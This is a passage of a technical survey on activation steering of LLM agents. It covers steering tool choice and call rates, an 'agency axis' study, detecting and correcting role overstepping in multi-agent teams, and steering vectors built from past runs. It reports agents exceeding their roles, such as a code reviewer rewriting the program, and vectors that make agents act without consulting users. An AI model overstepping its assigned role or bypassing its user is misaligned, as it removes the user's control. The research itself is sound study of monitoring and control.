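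The models probably adjust the arguments in response to the new tool's name, not to the steering itself. When the researchers wrote that name into the call without steering, the models adapted the arguments about equally well. The researchers also tried to steer an argument directly, from "Tokyo" to "Paris" with the tool unchanged. This failed in all 30 trials, but they steered only at the end of the prompt, not where the model writes the city.

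They also tried 16 switches on requests that suit several tools, such as help with planning a trip to Paris. They checked whether each call named the target tool, used valid argument names and included at least one word from the request. Steered calls passed all three checks in 6 to 8 cases, compared with 9 to 11 for calls with the name written in. Nobody ran these calls, so it is unclear how many would have helped the user.

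### Deciding whether to call a tool at all

An agent that can answer directly has to decide whether to use a tool before it picks one. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B's layer 18 activations, and it almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that did not. Yet the model called a tool for only about one in nine of the requests that needed one.

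Their method, the Activation Steering Adapter, first classifies the request as maths, code, search or translation. It then combines a vector for that domain with a general "needs a tool" vector and adds the result once, at the end of prefill:

$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,(\hat{v}_{\text{domain}} + \beta\,\hat{v}_{\text{general}}).$$

The gate $g$ depends on a probe's estimate of the probability that the request needs a tool. It is 1 if the probability is above a threshold $\tau$, −1 if it is below $1 - \tau$, and 0 in between. The same vector thus encourages some calls and discourages others. The published rates fit a test set with 96 requests of each kind, which gives these counts:

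| Version | Calls when a tool was needed (of 96) | Calls when no tool was needed (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11 | 14 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 20 | 26 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA, rank 16) | 56 | 44 |
| Full steering method | 34 | 5 |
| Steering without the gate | 35 | 48 |
| General vector only | 38 | 8 |
| Random direction | 10 | 8 |

The gate makes the biggest difference. Without it, steering produces about as many useful calls but almost ten times as many unnecessary ones. The domain vectors contribute little. Using the general vector alone produces four more useful calls and three more unnecessary ones, and differences that small could be chance. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, produces the largest number of useful calls but also calls a tool for nearly half of the requests that need none.

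Even the full method misses 62 of the 96 necessary calls. Because the probe is almost perfect, a program could read it and write the opening of a tool call whenever the probability is high. That should catch nearly all the necessary calls, so it is a more demanding baseline than a prompt with examples. Steering also made the calls less reliable. The share with valid arguments fell from 99% to 87%, and tool-name accuracy from 96% to 74%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the F1 score, which combines missed and unnecessary calls, rose from 0.58 to 0.80, compared with 0.62 for a prompting baseline. However, Wang and colleagues report results at the best steering strength for each domain, which overstates the method's performance, and much of the gain came from maths.

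In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) isolated the decision to call a tool with pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. Qwen3-8B calls the coding tool when asked to "write" a function but answers in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs where the verb had this effect, and averaged the difference in activations at layer 24 over 300 of them to get a steering vector. On 200 other pairs, adding the vector always produced a tool call for "discuss"-type requests, and subtracting it always prevented one for "write"-type requests.

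These perfect results are partly due to how the pairs were selected, so tests on other material are more informative. With its length adjusted, the vector also switched every decision in web search, database queries and email. On 160 requests that implied a need for a tool without asking for an action, subtracting the vector prevented 93% of calls. Gong and colleagues compare the vector with random directions, but not with an instruction to use or avoid tools. In the original pairs, changing one word of the request has the same effect as the vector.

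### A dial for tool use

In their study of tunable call rates, Chen and colleagues treated tool use as a matter of degree. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to begin its reply with a tool call, then took the difference of means between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked questions. The prompt offered a web search, a calculator and a Python interpreter as optional tools.

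Adding the vector at $\alpha = 2$ raised the call rate from 7% to 82% in Qwen3-4B and to 100% in four other models. At $\alpha = -2$, all five models stopped calling tools, including one that had called them for 83% of questions. Qwen3-4B still mostly chose sensible tools: all the new calls on factual questions went to search, 99% of those on arithmetic went to the calculator, and 90% of those on text and date problems went to Python. Two of the other models rarely chose Python at any strength, so steering made them call tools more often but did not improve their choice of tool.

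More tool calls are useful only on questions that the model can't answer by itself. The researchers tested this with PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities that range from famous, such as India (what is its capital?), to obscure, such as the Valea Seacă River (which country is it in?). Without steering, Qwen3-4B's tendency to call a tool was almost the same across the whole range, but steering added calls mainly on questions about obscure entities. Since every question receives the same vector, something else in the activations must already distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities.

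Removing the "calls a tool" direction by directional ablation unexpectedly raised Gemma-4-E4B's call rate from 37% to 90%. The model's activations normally had a negative component along this direction, so ablation, which sets that component to zero, increased it.

### From one decision to a longer run

Wang and colleagues' results, and most of Wu and colleagues', cover one decision in reply to one request. Two further tests steered single decisions in the middle of a conversation. Wu and colleagues took stored customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that serve simulated customers, and steered the next tool call. The call switched to the target tool in 31% to 43% of trials. Gong and colleagues used the telecom tasks of its successor, τ²-Bench, where contexts were 5,000 to 16,000 tokens long and the agent had 16 to 43 tools. Their coding vector, without adjustment,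 produced a call at 70% of the points where the agent would have replied in text, and prevented 37% of the calls the agent would have made. A random vector changed at most 1.5% of decisions. The coding vector works in realistic contexts, though much less reliably than on the coding pairs. Neither test shows whether the customer's problem was solved.

Wu and colleagues also ran 20 live airline tasks. At each tool call, they compared the agent's activations with the tool vectors and replaced the agent's choice if the closest vector belonged to a different tool. They did not add a vector to the activations. Across five models, the change in task success ranged from -30 to +5 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant.

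Chen and colleagues, who connected the search tool to the live web, found the clearest benefit of steering in complete runs. On questions about the most obscure tenth of PopQA's entities, steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29% with no searches to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. Combining steering with a prompt that encouraged searching raised accuracy to 58%. These runs are short, and the researchers chose questions for which searching is especially likely to help, so the gain would probably be smaller on questions with a more typical mix of entities.

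An earlier study by the same team followed agents through loops of reasoning and tool use until they gave a final answer. In Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, the model starts every turn with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". The researchers recorded activations at the marker before each heading and subtracted the average for a tool heading from the average for "Reasoning". Adding this vector at later markers should make tool calls rarer. Removing it by directional ablation should make them more common. Results for some of the models on maths problems and on questions about current facts look like this:

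| Model and task | Unsteered: calls per question, accuracy | Vector added | Vector ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.93, 51.0% | 0.35, 48.3% | 2.25, 48.8% |
| Mistral-Small, maths | 1.55, 76.0% | 0.13, 65.4% | 2.21, 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, current facts | 2.05, 56.0% | 1.50, 45.0% | 3.87, 44.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo, current facts | 1.19, 59.0% | 1.20, 47.0% | 1.87, 45.0% |

The researchers conclude that many calls in maths are redundant, while those for current facts are often necessary. The maths results for Llama support the first claim, since the agent made far fewer calls and lost less than three points of accuracy. The second claim is doubtful because accuracy on current facts fell about as much when steering increased the number of searches as when it reduced them. Mistral-Nemo searched just as often as before but lost 12 points, so a drop in searches can't explain that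 loss. The vector may have damaged the agent's reasoning in other ways. Steering also required a new prompt with headings, while the paper describes its baseline as using the benchmark's original tool prompt, so the change of prompt may have contributed too.

### Why should one direction work?

Researchers usually steer concepts that a model learned in training, such as honesty. But a model's only information about a company's own `get_weather` tool is a description in its context, so it is surprising that one fixed direction can control tool use.

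In the heading study, Chen and colleagues suggest that the format explains this puzzle. The headings reduce the decision to a single token, so intervening at that token may be enough even if the model has no stable representation of tool use. Consistent with this, activations at tool headings did not reliably align with the steering vector. In Llama-3.1-70B, the direction that best distinguished the headings was also not the best one for steering. A linear probe separated "Code" from "Reasoning" headings perfectly, but steering along its direction still left 1.24 calls per maths problem, compared with 0.24 for the difference of means.

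The format explains only part of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector from the headings still removed 64% of tool calls when the model wrote its actions in JSON, where the heading never appears. A vector from JSON removed only about 16% of calls when the model wrote its actions under headings.

The later study by Chen and colleagues suggests that a single vector can affect tool calls in general. They built their vector from search, calculator and Python calls, but it also suppressed calls to six other tools, including translation and email. For five of the six, it worked better than a vector made for that tool. This seems to conflict with the heading study, where the vectors for code, search and questions to the user were only moderately similar. The difference may come from the method, since each heading vector contrasts one particular tool with reasoning, while the later vector comes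 from the moment before a token that opens a call to any tool.

Gong and colleagues give the most detailed account of when a model calls a tool. They divided the prompt around the user's request into role instructions, tool descriptions and a template for writing calls, then measured how likely Qwen3-8B was to start a tool call. With all three parts, the probability was 85% for neutral coding requests and 0.4% for requests to discuss or explain. Without the template, it was almost zero for both kinds of request, and with only the template, it was over 99% for both. The template therefore makes the model very likely to call tools on coding tasks, and the tool descriptions help it avoid calling one when the request doesn't need it.

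On this account, "discuss" suppresses a call the model would otherwise tend to make, and the steering vector mostly reverses that suppression. To check this, the researchers broke down the output of the MLP steps in layers 20 to 23 into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does with activations. Features more active for "discuss"-type requests contributed nearly twice as much to the difference as those more active for "write"-type requests. Switching off the five most suppressive features made the model call a tool on 25.5% of requests where it had previously made no calls. Those five features are evidently part of the mechanism, but most of the suppression remained without them.

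These explanations are compatible if the weights store the general skill of calling tools and the context supplies the particular tools. A direction for whether to call a tool should then carry over to new tools, as it did in both studies that tried it, while a direction for which tool to call should depend on the list in the context. Wu and colleagues found this dependence when they replaced the tool names with synonyms. At the middle layers, the old tool vectors steered the model to only 13 to 44 of 210 targets under their new names, while vectors rebuilt on the new list steered it to 60 to 132. An operator could therefore keep one "calls a tool" vector as the list of tools changes, but would need to rebuild the vectors for individual tools.

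This may not hold equally well across models. Gong and colleagues found the same imbalance between suppressing and promoting features in all seven models they tested. In Granite-3.3-8B, though, the coding vector switched only 43% of decisions in other domains and prevented only 36% of calls on requests that did not ask for an action.

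## Can steering change how independently an agent acts?

When an agent has a tool for asking its user questions, deciding whether to call a tool also means deciding whether to involve a person. In March 2026, Yap tried to steer that decision in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. Yap wanted separate controls for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (how readily the agent takes chances) and deference. One vector made the agent ask far fewer questions and do far more, but the five controls turned out not to be separate.

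### From a probe to a steering vector

Yap trained nine sparse autoencoders on the model's residual stream, at four depths. The one for autonomy was trained on layer 22 and has 16,384 features. For each token, it sets all but the 64 largest activations to zero.

The training data were pairs of prompts, one meant to bring out a trait and the other to suppress it. For each prompt, the SAE turned the activation at the last token into a list of feature values $z$. A linear probe with weights $w_{\text{probe}}$ learned to predict from $z$ whether the prompt was meant to bring out the trait (1) or suppress it (0).

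The probe has one weight per feature, 16,384 in all, while the residual stream has only 2,048 entries, so one can't add the weights to it directly. The SAE's decoder solves this problem because it holds a direction in the residual stream, $d_j$, for every feature $j$. Multiplying each direction by its feature's weight and summing gives the steering vector:

$$v = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w_{\text{probe}} = \sum_j w_j\, d_j.$$

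The transpose appears because this study stores the directions as rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Suppose there are only three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the probe gives them weights of 2, −1 and 0. Then $v = (2 - 0.6,\ -0.8) = (1.4, -0.8)$. The weighted sum adds the directions of features that go with the trait, subtracts those of features that go against it, and leaves out irrelevant features.

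Yap chose this route over turning single features up or down inside the SAE because of the 64-feature limit. Boosting a feature that stays outside the top 64 has no effect, and changes to the others take effect in jumps. This is a good reason not to edit inside the SAE, but one could still steer with a single feature by adding its direction straight to the residual stream. The autonomy vector relies on fairly few features, with 48 accounting for half of its squared length. Nobody has checked which texts activate those 48, so the vector's only label is the name of the trait in the training prompts. The study also didn't try an ordinary difference of means, which might have worked as well without an SAE.

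### What happened in 1,800 runs

The test had 50 scenarios from coding, research, communication and data analysis. In each, the agent had up to five turns and could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user. Yap ran every scenario once without steering and once under each of 35 combinations of vector, strength and tokens steered, for a total of 1,800 runs.

The unsteered agent was timid. Questions to the user made up 78% of its tool calls, it never ran code, and in 38% of scenarios it called no tool at all. These are the averages per scenario with the autonomy vector added at every token:

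| Strength $\alpha$ | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

At $\alpha = 2$ the agent almost stopped asking questions and made seven times as many other tool calls, about half of which ran code. At $\alpha = 1$ it seems to have asked more questions than before, though the increase could be chance. If the increase is real, weak steering made the agent more likely to call any tool, including the one for asking questions, and only stronger steering made it ask less while acting more.

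Yap summarises the increase in other calls with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The reported value at $\alpha = 2$ is 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.43. The printed standard deviations, 0.85 without steering and 2.14 with it, give a slightly larger figure:

$$d = \frac{2.10 - 0.30}{\sqrt{(0.85^2 + 2.14^2)/2}} \approx \frac{1.80}{1.63} \approx 1.1.$$

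The difference between the two figures is small compared with the width of the interval, and both show a large effect. None of the measures records whether the agent completed its task, so it is unclear whether the effect helped the user.

### Three responses to a stronger push

The autonomy vector's effect on other calls rose with strength, levelled off and then fell sharply. The deference vector behaved similarly but had a narrower useful range. When Yap applied it only during prefill, other calls averaged 0.58 at $\alpha = 1$, 1.46 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.20 at $\alpha = 3$, where 84% of runs had no tool call. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas, 2025) found the same rise and fall across 50 behaviours, including personality traits and writing styles.

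With the tool-use vector, the share of runs without any tool call rose from 38% to 58% at $\alpha = 2$, then fell to 26% at $\alpha = 3$. At $\alpha = 3$ the agent averaged 4.26 calls per scenario, 88% of them web searches. Yap interprets this as a transition into a new and stable mode of behaviour, but the numbers are also consistent with less orderly behaviour. The average number of other calls rose from 1.48 to 4.00 between the two strengths, yet the effect size fell from 0.63 to 0.39. That can only happen if the number of calls varied much more between runs at the higher strength, where the effect size implies a standard deviation of about 13 calls. A few runs must therefore have made very many searches, while a quarter still made no calls.

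The vectors for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed behaviour. The agent asked fewer questions as the steering strength increased, but it did little else instead.

Neither probe accuracy nor vector length predicted which of these patterns a trait would follow. The same $\alpha$ also changes the activations by different amounts for different traits, because the deference vector is 2.7 times as long as the autonomy vector. An operator would have to calibrate each vector separately.

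### Two good probes, one useful vector

The probes for risk calibration and tool use read the same SAE at the same layer and were almost equally accurate. On pairs held out from training, their $R^2$ (the share of variation in the labels that a probe explains) was 0.795 and 0.792, respectively. The two vectors have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles. Adding the tool-use vector made the agent search instead of asking questions, while adding the risk vector only made it stop asking. Yap concludes that the risk direction correlates with bold or cautious behaviour but does not cause it.

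How well a vector separates two sets of examples does not predict how well it steers, as Bas also found. A probe that reads the last token of a prompt may detect only that the prompt is boldly worded.

The contrast between the risk and tool-use vectors is less clear than it looks. Yap gives the risk vector's best effect on other tool calls as 0.00, but a table comparing the traits at $\alpha = 2$ puts it at 0.26, against 0.62 for the tool-use vector. With 50 scenarios, each of those figures has a margin of error of roughly ±0.4, so the ranges overlap. The study also calls the risk direction "causally inert", which is too strong for a vector that almost eliminated the agent's questions. It measured risk crudely, as the share of calls that ran code or wrote a file, which is weak evidence of tolerance of uncertainty. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reports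 that steering can change risk-taking in choices between lotteries.

### Steering after the prompt did nothing

Yap also varied which tokens received the autonomy vector. The results at $\alpha = 2$ were:

| Tokens steered | Questions to the user | Other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Decoding only | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Prefill only | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| All | 0.12 | 2.10 |

Steering only the tokens that the model generated made no significant difference. Yap's explanation is that the model decides whether to ask or act while it processes the prompt, and then carries that decision forward. Three-quarters of the model's layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of looking back at each one. A decision stored in that summary could guide everything the model writes next.

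This account does not explain why steering all tokens produced nearly twice as many other calls as steering the prompt alone. If the decision were complete by the end of the prompt, steering during decoding should add nothing. A simpler explanation does not depend on the type of layer. A model computes the first token of its reply from the last token of the prompt, so steering that begins with decoding starts too late to affect that token. Steering only the last prompt token would test this explanation, and repeating the experiment on a model with only standard attention layers would show whether Gated DeltaNet matters.

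### Is there a single "agency axis"?

The claim in the title of Yap's paper is "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits". It rests on measuring what every vector does to every trait. The table gives the effect sizes at $\alpha = 2$:

| Vector added | No question asked (autonomy) | Other tool calls (tool use) | Number of turns (persistence) | Share of calls that run code or write files (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
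| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

None of the five vectors affected its own trait more than every other trait, and all of them made the agent look more autonomous. Yap therefore thinks they all change a single underlying disposition to either act or defer to the user.

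Part of this agreement comes from the definitions. A run scores 1 for autonomy if it contains no question to the user and 1 for deference if it contains any, so any vector that raises one score must lower the other by the same amount. The table omits deference for this reason. Yap acknowledges that the two scores are linked and relies on the measures of tool use and risk, which come from separate counts.

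The autonomy measure also gives a high score to an agent that does nothing, as it did in the collapsed runs at $\alpha = 5$. The 38% of unsteered runs without a tool call had a perfect autonomy score. The two largest effects in the table are both 1.29 and belong to the two vectors that only suppress behaviour. The identical values suggest a ceiling. If 23 of the 50 unsteered runs contained a question and no steered run did, the formula gives 1.29, regardless of what else the agent did.

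The column for other tool calls is more informative. The vectors for autonomy, tool use and deference significantly increased these calls. The vectors for persistence and risk did not, and they also shortened the runs. A single axis from deferring to acting has no position for an agent that stops asking and gives up instead of continuing the task.

Even the vectors that made the agent more active changed its behaviour in different ways. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while almost all calls under the tool-use vector at $\alpha = 3$ were web searches. Oddly, adding the deference vector made the agent *less* deferential by the study's measure. The training prompts defined deference as taking instructions literally and not challenging them or offering suggestions. An agent like that may well ask fewer questions, so the vector could match its definition while the measure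 captured something else.

All five vectors reduced questions, although they are nearly at right angles to one another. Those angles are hard to interpret because most of the vectors come from different layers. If they really are different directions, they may lead to the same behaviour by different routes, as Yap suggests. Or asking may simply have been this agent's habit, which a strong enough push in any direction would disrupt. The study has no random-direction control that could distinguish these explanations. Disruption alone is unlikely to make an agent start running code, so the autonomy vector probably does more than that, but disruption may fully explain the effects of the persistence and risk vectors.

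Evidence from outside the study doesn't favour a single axis either. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27,803 recorded runs by agents built on 80 models to find patterns of action that distinguish the models. Two factors explained 78% of the variation: how constantly a model states plans, and how much it analyses each result before acting. The comparison is loose, because differences between models need not match the ways one model can change, and neither factor is about asking the user.

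### Saying and doing

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They built steering vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, including nine relevant to agents, such as "autonomous", "resourceful" and "collaborative". Gpt-oss-20b rated all the answers from 0 to 100, including its own, which may have biased its scores. All nine traits scored at least 70 without steering, and the strongest steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers conclude that these traits are part of how the models normally work, which leaves little for steering to amplify.

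The two studies used different models and also measured different things. Zeng and colleagues described a situation, asked "How would you proceed?" and rated a single written answer. A model can write a confident plan and still ask the user for help once it has real tools. A score of 70 also leaves room for a gain of at most 30 points. For both reasons, their small gains are weak evidence that it is hard to steer how independently an agent acts.

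Whether an agent should ask the user fewer questions depends on what information it already has. Chen and colleagues' study of headings included tasks in which the user had left out important details. Steering the agents away from tools, including the one for asking, made them recover far fewer of those details in every model tested. Steering can also push an agent towards asking. In an example from *RealControlBench* (2026), Qwen3-8B, steered at layer 18, asks a clarifying question before it calls a tool and then uses the stock symbol that the user supplies. An operator would want to steer towards asking for some requests and away from it for others, which a constant vector can't do.

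### Keeping the agents in a team to their roles

*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) addresses that problem in multi-agent teams by making the strength of the steering depend on what the agent is doing. The study used ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. Agents in such teams often do each other's jobs, which the researchers call role overstepping. For example, a code reviewer told only to comment may rewrite the program.

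Their method needs two things for each role. One is a role vector, the average difference between activations with and without the role's instructions in front of the same subtask. The vector thus reinforces something that the prompt already contains. The other is a detector, a linear probe trained on the final activations of finished outputs that kept to the role or overstepped it. While the agent writes, the detector estimates the probability $p$ of overstepping at every token and scales the push accordingly:

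$$h' = h + \alpha\, p\, v_{\text{role}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1.2$, the value for Qwen2.5-7B, the push is $0.12\,v_{\text{role}}$ when $p$ is 0.1 and $1.08\,v_{\text{role}}$ when $p$ is 0.9, so an agent that is doing its own job gets only a small push. In one example, the probability $p$ began to rise before the code reviewer started to write code, which is when a correction is most useful.

Yang and colleagues built the vectors and detectors on one set of programming tasks and tested them on 1,200 others. They steered only the roles that often overstepped, which in ChatDev were the chief executive, the chief product officer and the code reviewer. GPT-4o judged whether an agent had overstepped, and agreed with the researchers' own labels in 96% to 100% of the cases they checked, depending on the role. With Qwen2.5-7B in ChatDev, the results were:

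| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Outputs that overstepped | Quality | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 42.7% | 987 | 0.755 | 341 | 37,700 |
| Prompt with two examples | 25.9% | 389 | 0.813 | 294 | 31,900 |
| Check and rewrite | 15.3% | 257 | 0.811 | 461 | 51,300 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 11.5% | 196 | 0.830 | 228 | 26,100 |
| Steering, constant strength | 5.9% | 93 | 0.821 | 207 | 22,800 |
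| Steering, strength scaled by $p$ | 7.8% | 132 | 0.838 | 211 | 24,300 |

Scaled steering cut the number of outputs in which agents overstepped their roles by 87%. It also made the team 1.6 times as fast, since agents that keep to their own jobs write less. The check-and-rewrite method, in which GPT-4o reviews every response and sends bad ones back, improved quality but used more time and tokens than no intervention. The fine-tuning baseline, from *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (2026), came close to steering in quality, but preparing it took nearly nine times as much computation per role.

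Constant steering reduced overstepping even more than scaled steering because it did not depend on the detector flagging a problem. However, it gave lower-quality outputs and occasionally made agents that had been doing their jobs properly produce meaningless text. Turning steering on only when the detector's probability exceeded 0.5 left more overstepping than scaling did and also gave lower quality. Scaling mainly helps by protecting outputs that need no correction.

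Steering raised quality by 10% to 11% over the original team across both systems and both models tested. Adding one good and one bad example to the prompt produced between 37% and 69% of the gain from steering, depending on the system and the model. A program can also score well without working as the user wanted, because the quality score averages whether the program is free of placeholder code, whether it runs, and how similar its text is to the request according to an embedding model.

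The successful steering of these agents while they wrote may be compatible with Yap's result for decoding, although the two seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues steer the last token of the current text at each step. At the first step, that token is the end of the prompt, which Yap's decoding-only condition would have missed. Yang and colleagues also use a detector that keeps responding as the output develops, so their method can correct an agent that starts within its role and later drifts out of it. A decision about whether to ask the user may be harder to correct once the reply is under way.

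## Can steering improve an agent's plans and help it finish long tasks?

A steering vector that makes an agent keep to its role or call a tool more often changes one habit, but to finish a long task, an agent has to choose many different actions in a workable order and recover when one fails. Several studies have tried to improve all of these abilities at once by building steering vectors from whole trajectories, both successful and failed. The steered agents usually finished more tasks. The evidence that they planned better is much weaker, because an agent can also finish more tasks just by no longer repeating itself.

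### Turning past runs into a steering vector

Neural Procedural Memory, which Zhao and colleagues published in June 2026, uses steering as a memory for skills. Agents more often keep such a memory as text, which a program retrieves and adds to the prompt. The researchers' objection to text is that an agent may understand an instruction and still not carry it out. Their alternative has five steps:

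1. The model attempts each training task 16 times, with enough randomness that some attempts may succeed and others fail.
2. The researchers form contrastive pairs in two ways. A whole-run pair sets a successful trajectory against a failed one on the same task, using the activation at the last token of each. A step-level pair comes from a single failed trajectory and sets its faulty steps (repeated or invalid commands) against the rest, using averages over all their tokens.
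3. They store these activations for each past task. For Qwen3-4B, this takes 45 kilobytes per trajectory, however long the run was.
4. For a new task, a program retrieves the eight most similar past tasks and picks one kind of pair. It uses step-level pairs if successful runs on those tasks were more than 1.5 times as long as the benchmark's average, since long tasks tend to fail through loops. Otherwise it uses whole-run pairs.
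5. The program centres the stored activations to remove what the good and bad examples share, and takes the direction along which they still vary most (the first principal component). It adds this vector at three layers while the agent generates text.

The program also limits the steering strength. From a fixed list $\mathcal{A}$ of candidates, it chooses

$$\alpha^* = \max\{\alpha \in \mathcal{A} : D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\alpha) \le \epsilon\},$$

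where $P$ and $P_\alpha$ are the next-token probabilities without and with steering, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. This is the strongest push that keeps the output reasonably close to normal.

The rule in step 4 compares a task with others from the same benchmark, so it can't choose step-level pairs for every task in a benchmark, even when they work better. Step-level pairs did well on ALFWorld, and whole-run pairs did well on WebShop. The rule sometimes scored lower than the better kind of pair alone.

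### Three small models in four environments

Zhao and colleagues compared their retrieved vectors with two kinds of text and two fixed vectors. "Insights" are general advice, such as checking the price before buying. "Workflows" are command sequences with blanks, such as going to a cleaning location and then cleaning the object. The fixed vectors, contrastive activation addition (CAA) and Mass-Mean, come from the whole dataset and are the same for every task. ALFWorld scores are percentages of tasks completed, and the other scores are average rewards out of 100.

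| Model and environment | No memory | Insights | Workflows | CAA | Mass-Mean | Retrieved vectors | Retrieved vectors and workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B, ALFWorld | 23.88 | 28.36 | 32.84 | 23.88 | 26.87 | 31.34 | 38.81 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, WebShop | 32.21 | 47.96 | 54.97 | 13.85 | 34.21 | 43.53 | 51.21 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, ScienceWorld | 7.29 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 6.29 | 8.02 | 8.70 | 10.97 |
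| MiniCPM3-4B, BabyAI | 27.00 | 27.78 | 32.39 | 30.29 | 29.73 | 31.91 | 36.90 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, average | 22.60 | 28.53 | 32.68 | 18.58 | 24.71 | 28.87 | 34.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 30.60 | 44.03 | 52.99 | 26.87 | 29.10 | 40.30 | 61.19 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 44.81 | 40.72 | 45.73 | 25.52 | 39.07 | 48.00 | 47.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 18.40 | 22.59 | 23.59 | 11.48 | 18.16 | 18.20 | 21.97 |
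| Qwen3-4B, BabyAI | 18.75 | 12.09 | 14.60 | 3.48 | 17.82 | 19.04 | 19.38 |
| Qwen3-4B, average | 28.14 | 29.86 | 34.23 | 16.84 | 26.04 | 31.39 | 37.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 39.55 | 46.27 | 62.69 | 47.01 | 49.25 | 56.72 | 66.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 46.25 | 45.22 | 48.93 | 20.66 | 44.26 | 48.24 | 53.94 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 24.98 | 28.09 | 29.57 | 9.17 | 25.32 | 26.07 | 31.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, BabyAI | 11.74 | 7.77 | 10.40 | 14.31 | 8.71 | 14.26 | 15.31 |
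| Qwen3-8B, average | 30.63 | 31.84 | 37.90 | 22.79 | 31.89 | 36.32 | 41.89 |

In every model, the retrieved vectors scored higher on average than insights or no memory, but lower than workflows. However, three-quarters of Qwen3-8B's gain from steering came from ALFWorld, where the steered agent completed 23 more of the 134 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. It gained between 1 and 3 points in each of the other three environments. On ScienceWorld, where experiments require doing steps in the right order, steering changed the three models' scores by +1.4, −0.2 and +1.1 points.

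Workflows did better than steering in 9 of the 12 direct comparisons. Two of the exceptions were on BabyAI, where both Qwen models did worse with workflows than with no memory. Adding steering to workflows helped in 10 of the 12 cases and raised the averages by 1.8 to 4.0 points. On ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, the gain was only five extra tasks, but the same pattern appeared in all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

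A better text baseline might close this gap. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compares workflows with "skills", which are cleaned-up written procedures built from the same trajectories. Skills scored 6.06 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.76 to 11.36). They mostly helped by making the agent's procedure more consistent, for example in which checks it ran and which pitfalls it avoided, and rarely by supplying missing facts. This weakens the argument that text conveys procedures poorly. The benchmarks differ, so we don't know whether steering would add anything to skills.

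Steering uses less of the context, but it doesn't shorten the time to the first token. Retrieving and processing the text takes about 294 milliseconds, while retrieving the activations, building the vector, testing strengths and processing the shorter prompt together take 293.

### Why fixed vectors did harm

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) scored below the no-memory baseline in 8 of 12 cases. On WebShop, it lowered MiniCPM3-4B's score from 32.21 to 13.85. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a single steering vector averaged over a whole dataset can't capture skills that differ from task to task.

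Part of their analysis supports this. As they pooled more past tasks, the vector's components for general habits, such as basic exploration, kept growing, while those for specific skills, such as placing objects, peaked at a moderate number of tasks and then declined.

But Mass-Mean also uses a fixed vector, and both methods are based on differences between averages. Mass-Mean stayed within about two points of the no-memory baseline on average, while CAA scored 6 to 9 points lower than Mass-Mean. Something other than the use of a fixed vector must have caused most of CAA's damage, and steering too strongly is an obvious candidate. The retrieved vectors differ from the fixed ones in several ways, including the extraction method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of retrieval. The study also lacks a random-direction control.

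### From 33 steps to 14

The researchers illustrate the effect with one of ALFWorld's heating tasks. The unsteered run took 33 steps. With the whole-run vector, it took 14.

To describe what changed inside Qwen3-4B, they learned a dictionary of 16 directions from its activations at layer 18, in much the same way as one trains an SAE. At most three directions are active at once, and three of the 16 never were. Another LLM, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the labels. These are the features that the researchers mention for the heating task:

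| Feature | Active in steps of successful runs | Active in steps of failed runs | Change in the heating task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the first search for food | 67.1% | 28.4% | More active early on with the whole-run vector |
| Putting the prepared object in place | 33.0% | 21.9% | Stays active with the whole-run vector |
| Searching cabinets systematically | 60.0% | 38.9% | Stronger with the step-level vector |
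| Opening containers to search | 37.6% | 20.4% | Stronger with the step-level vector |
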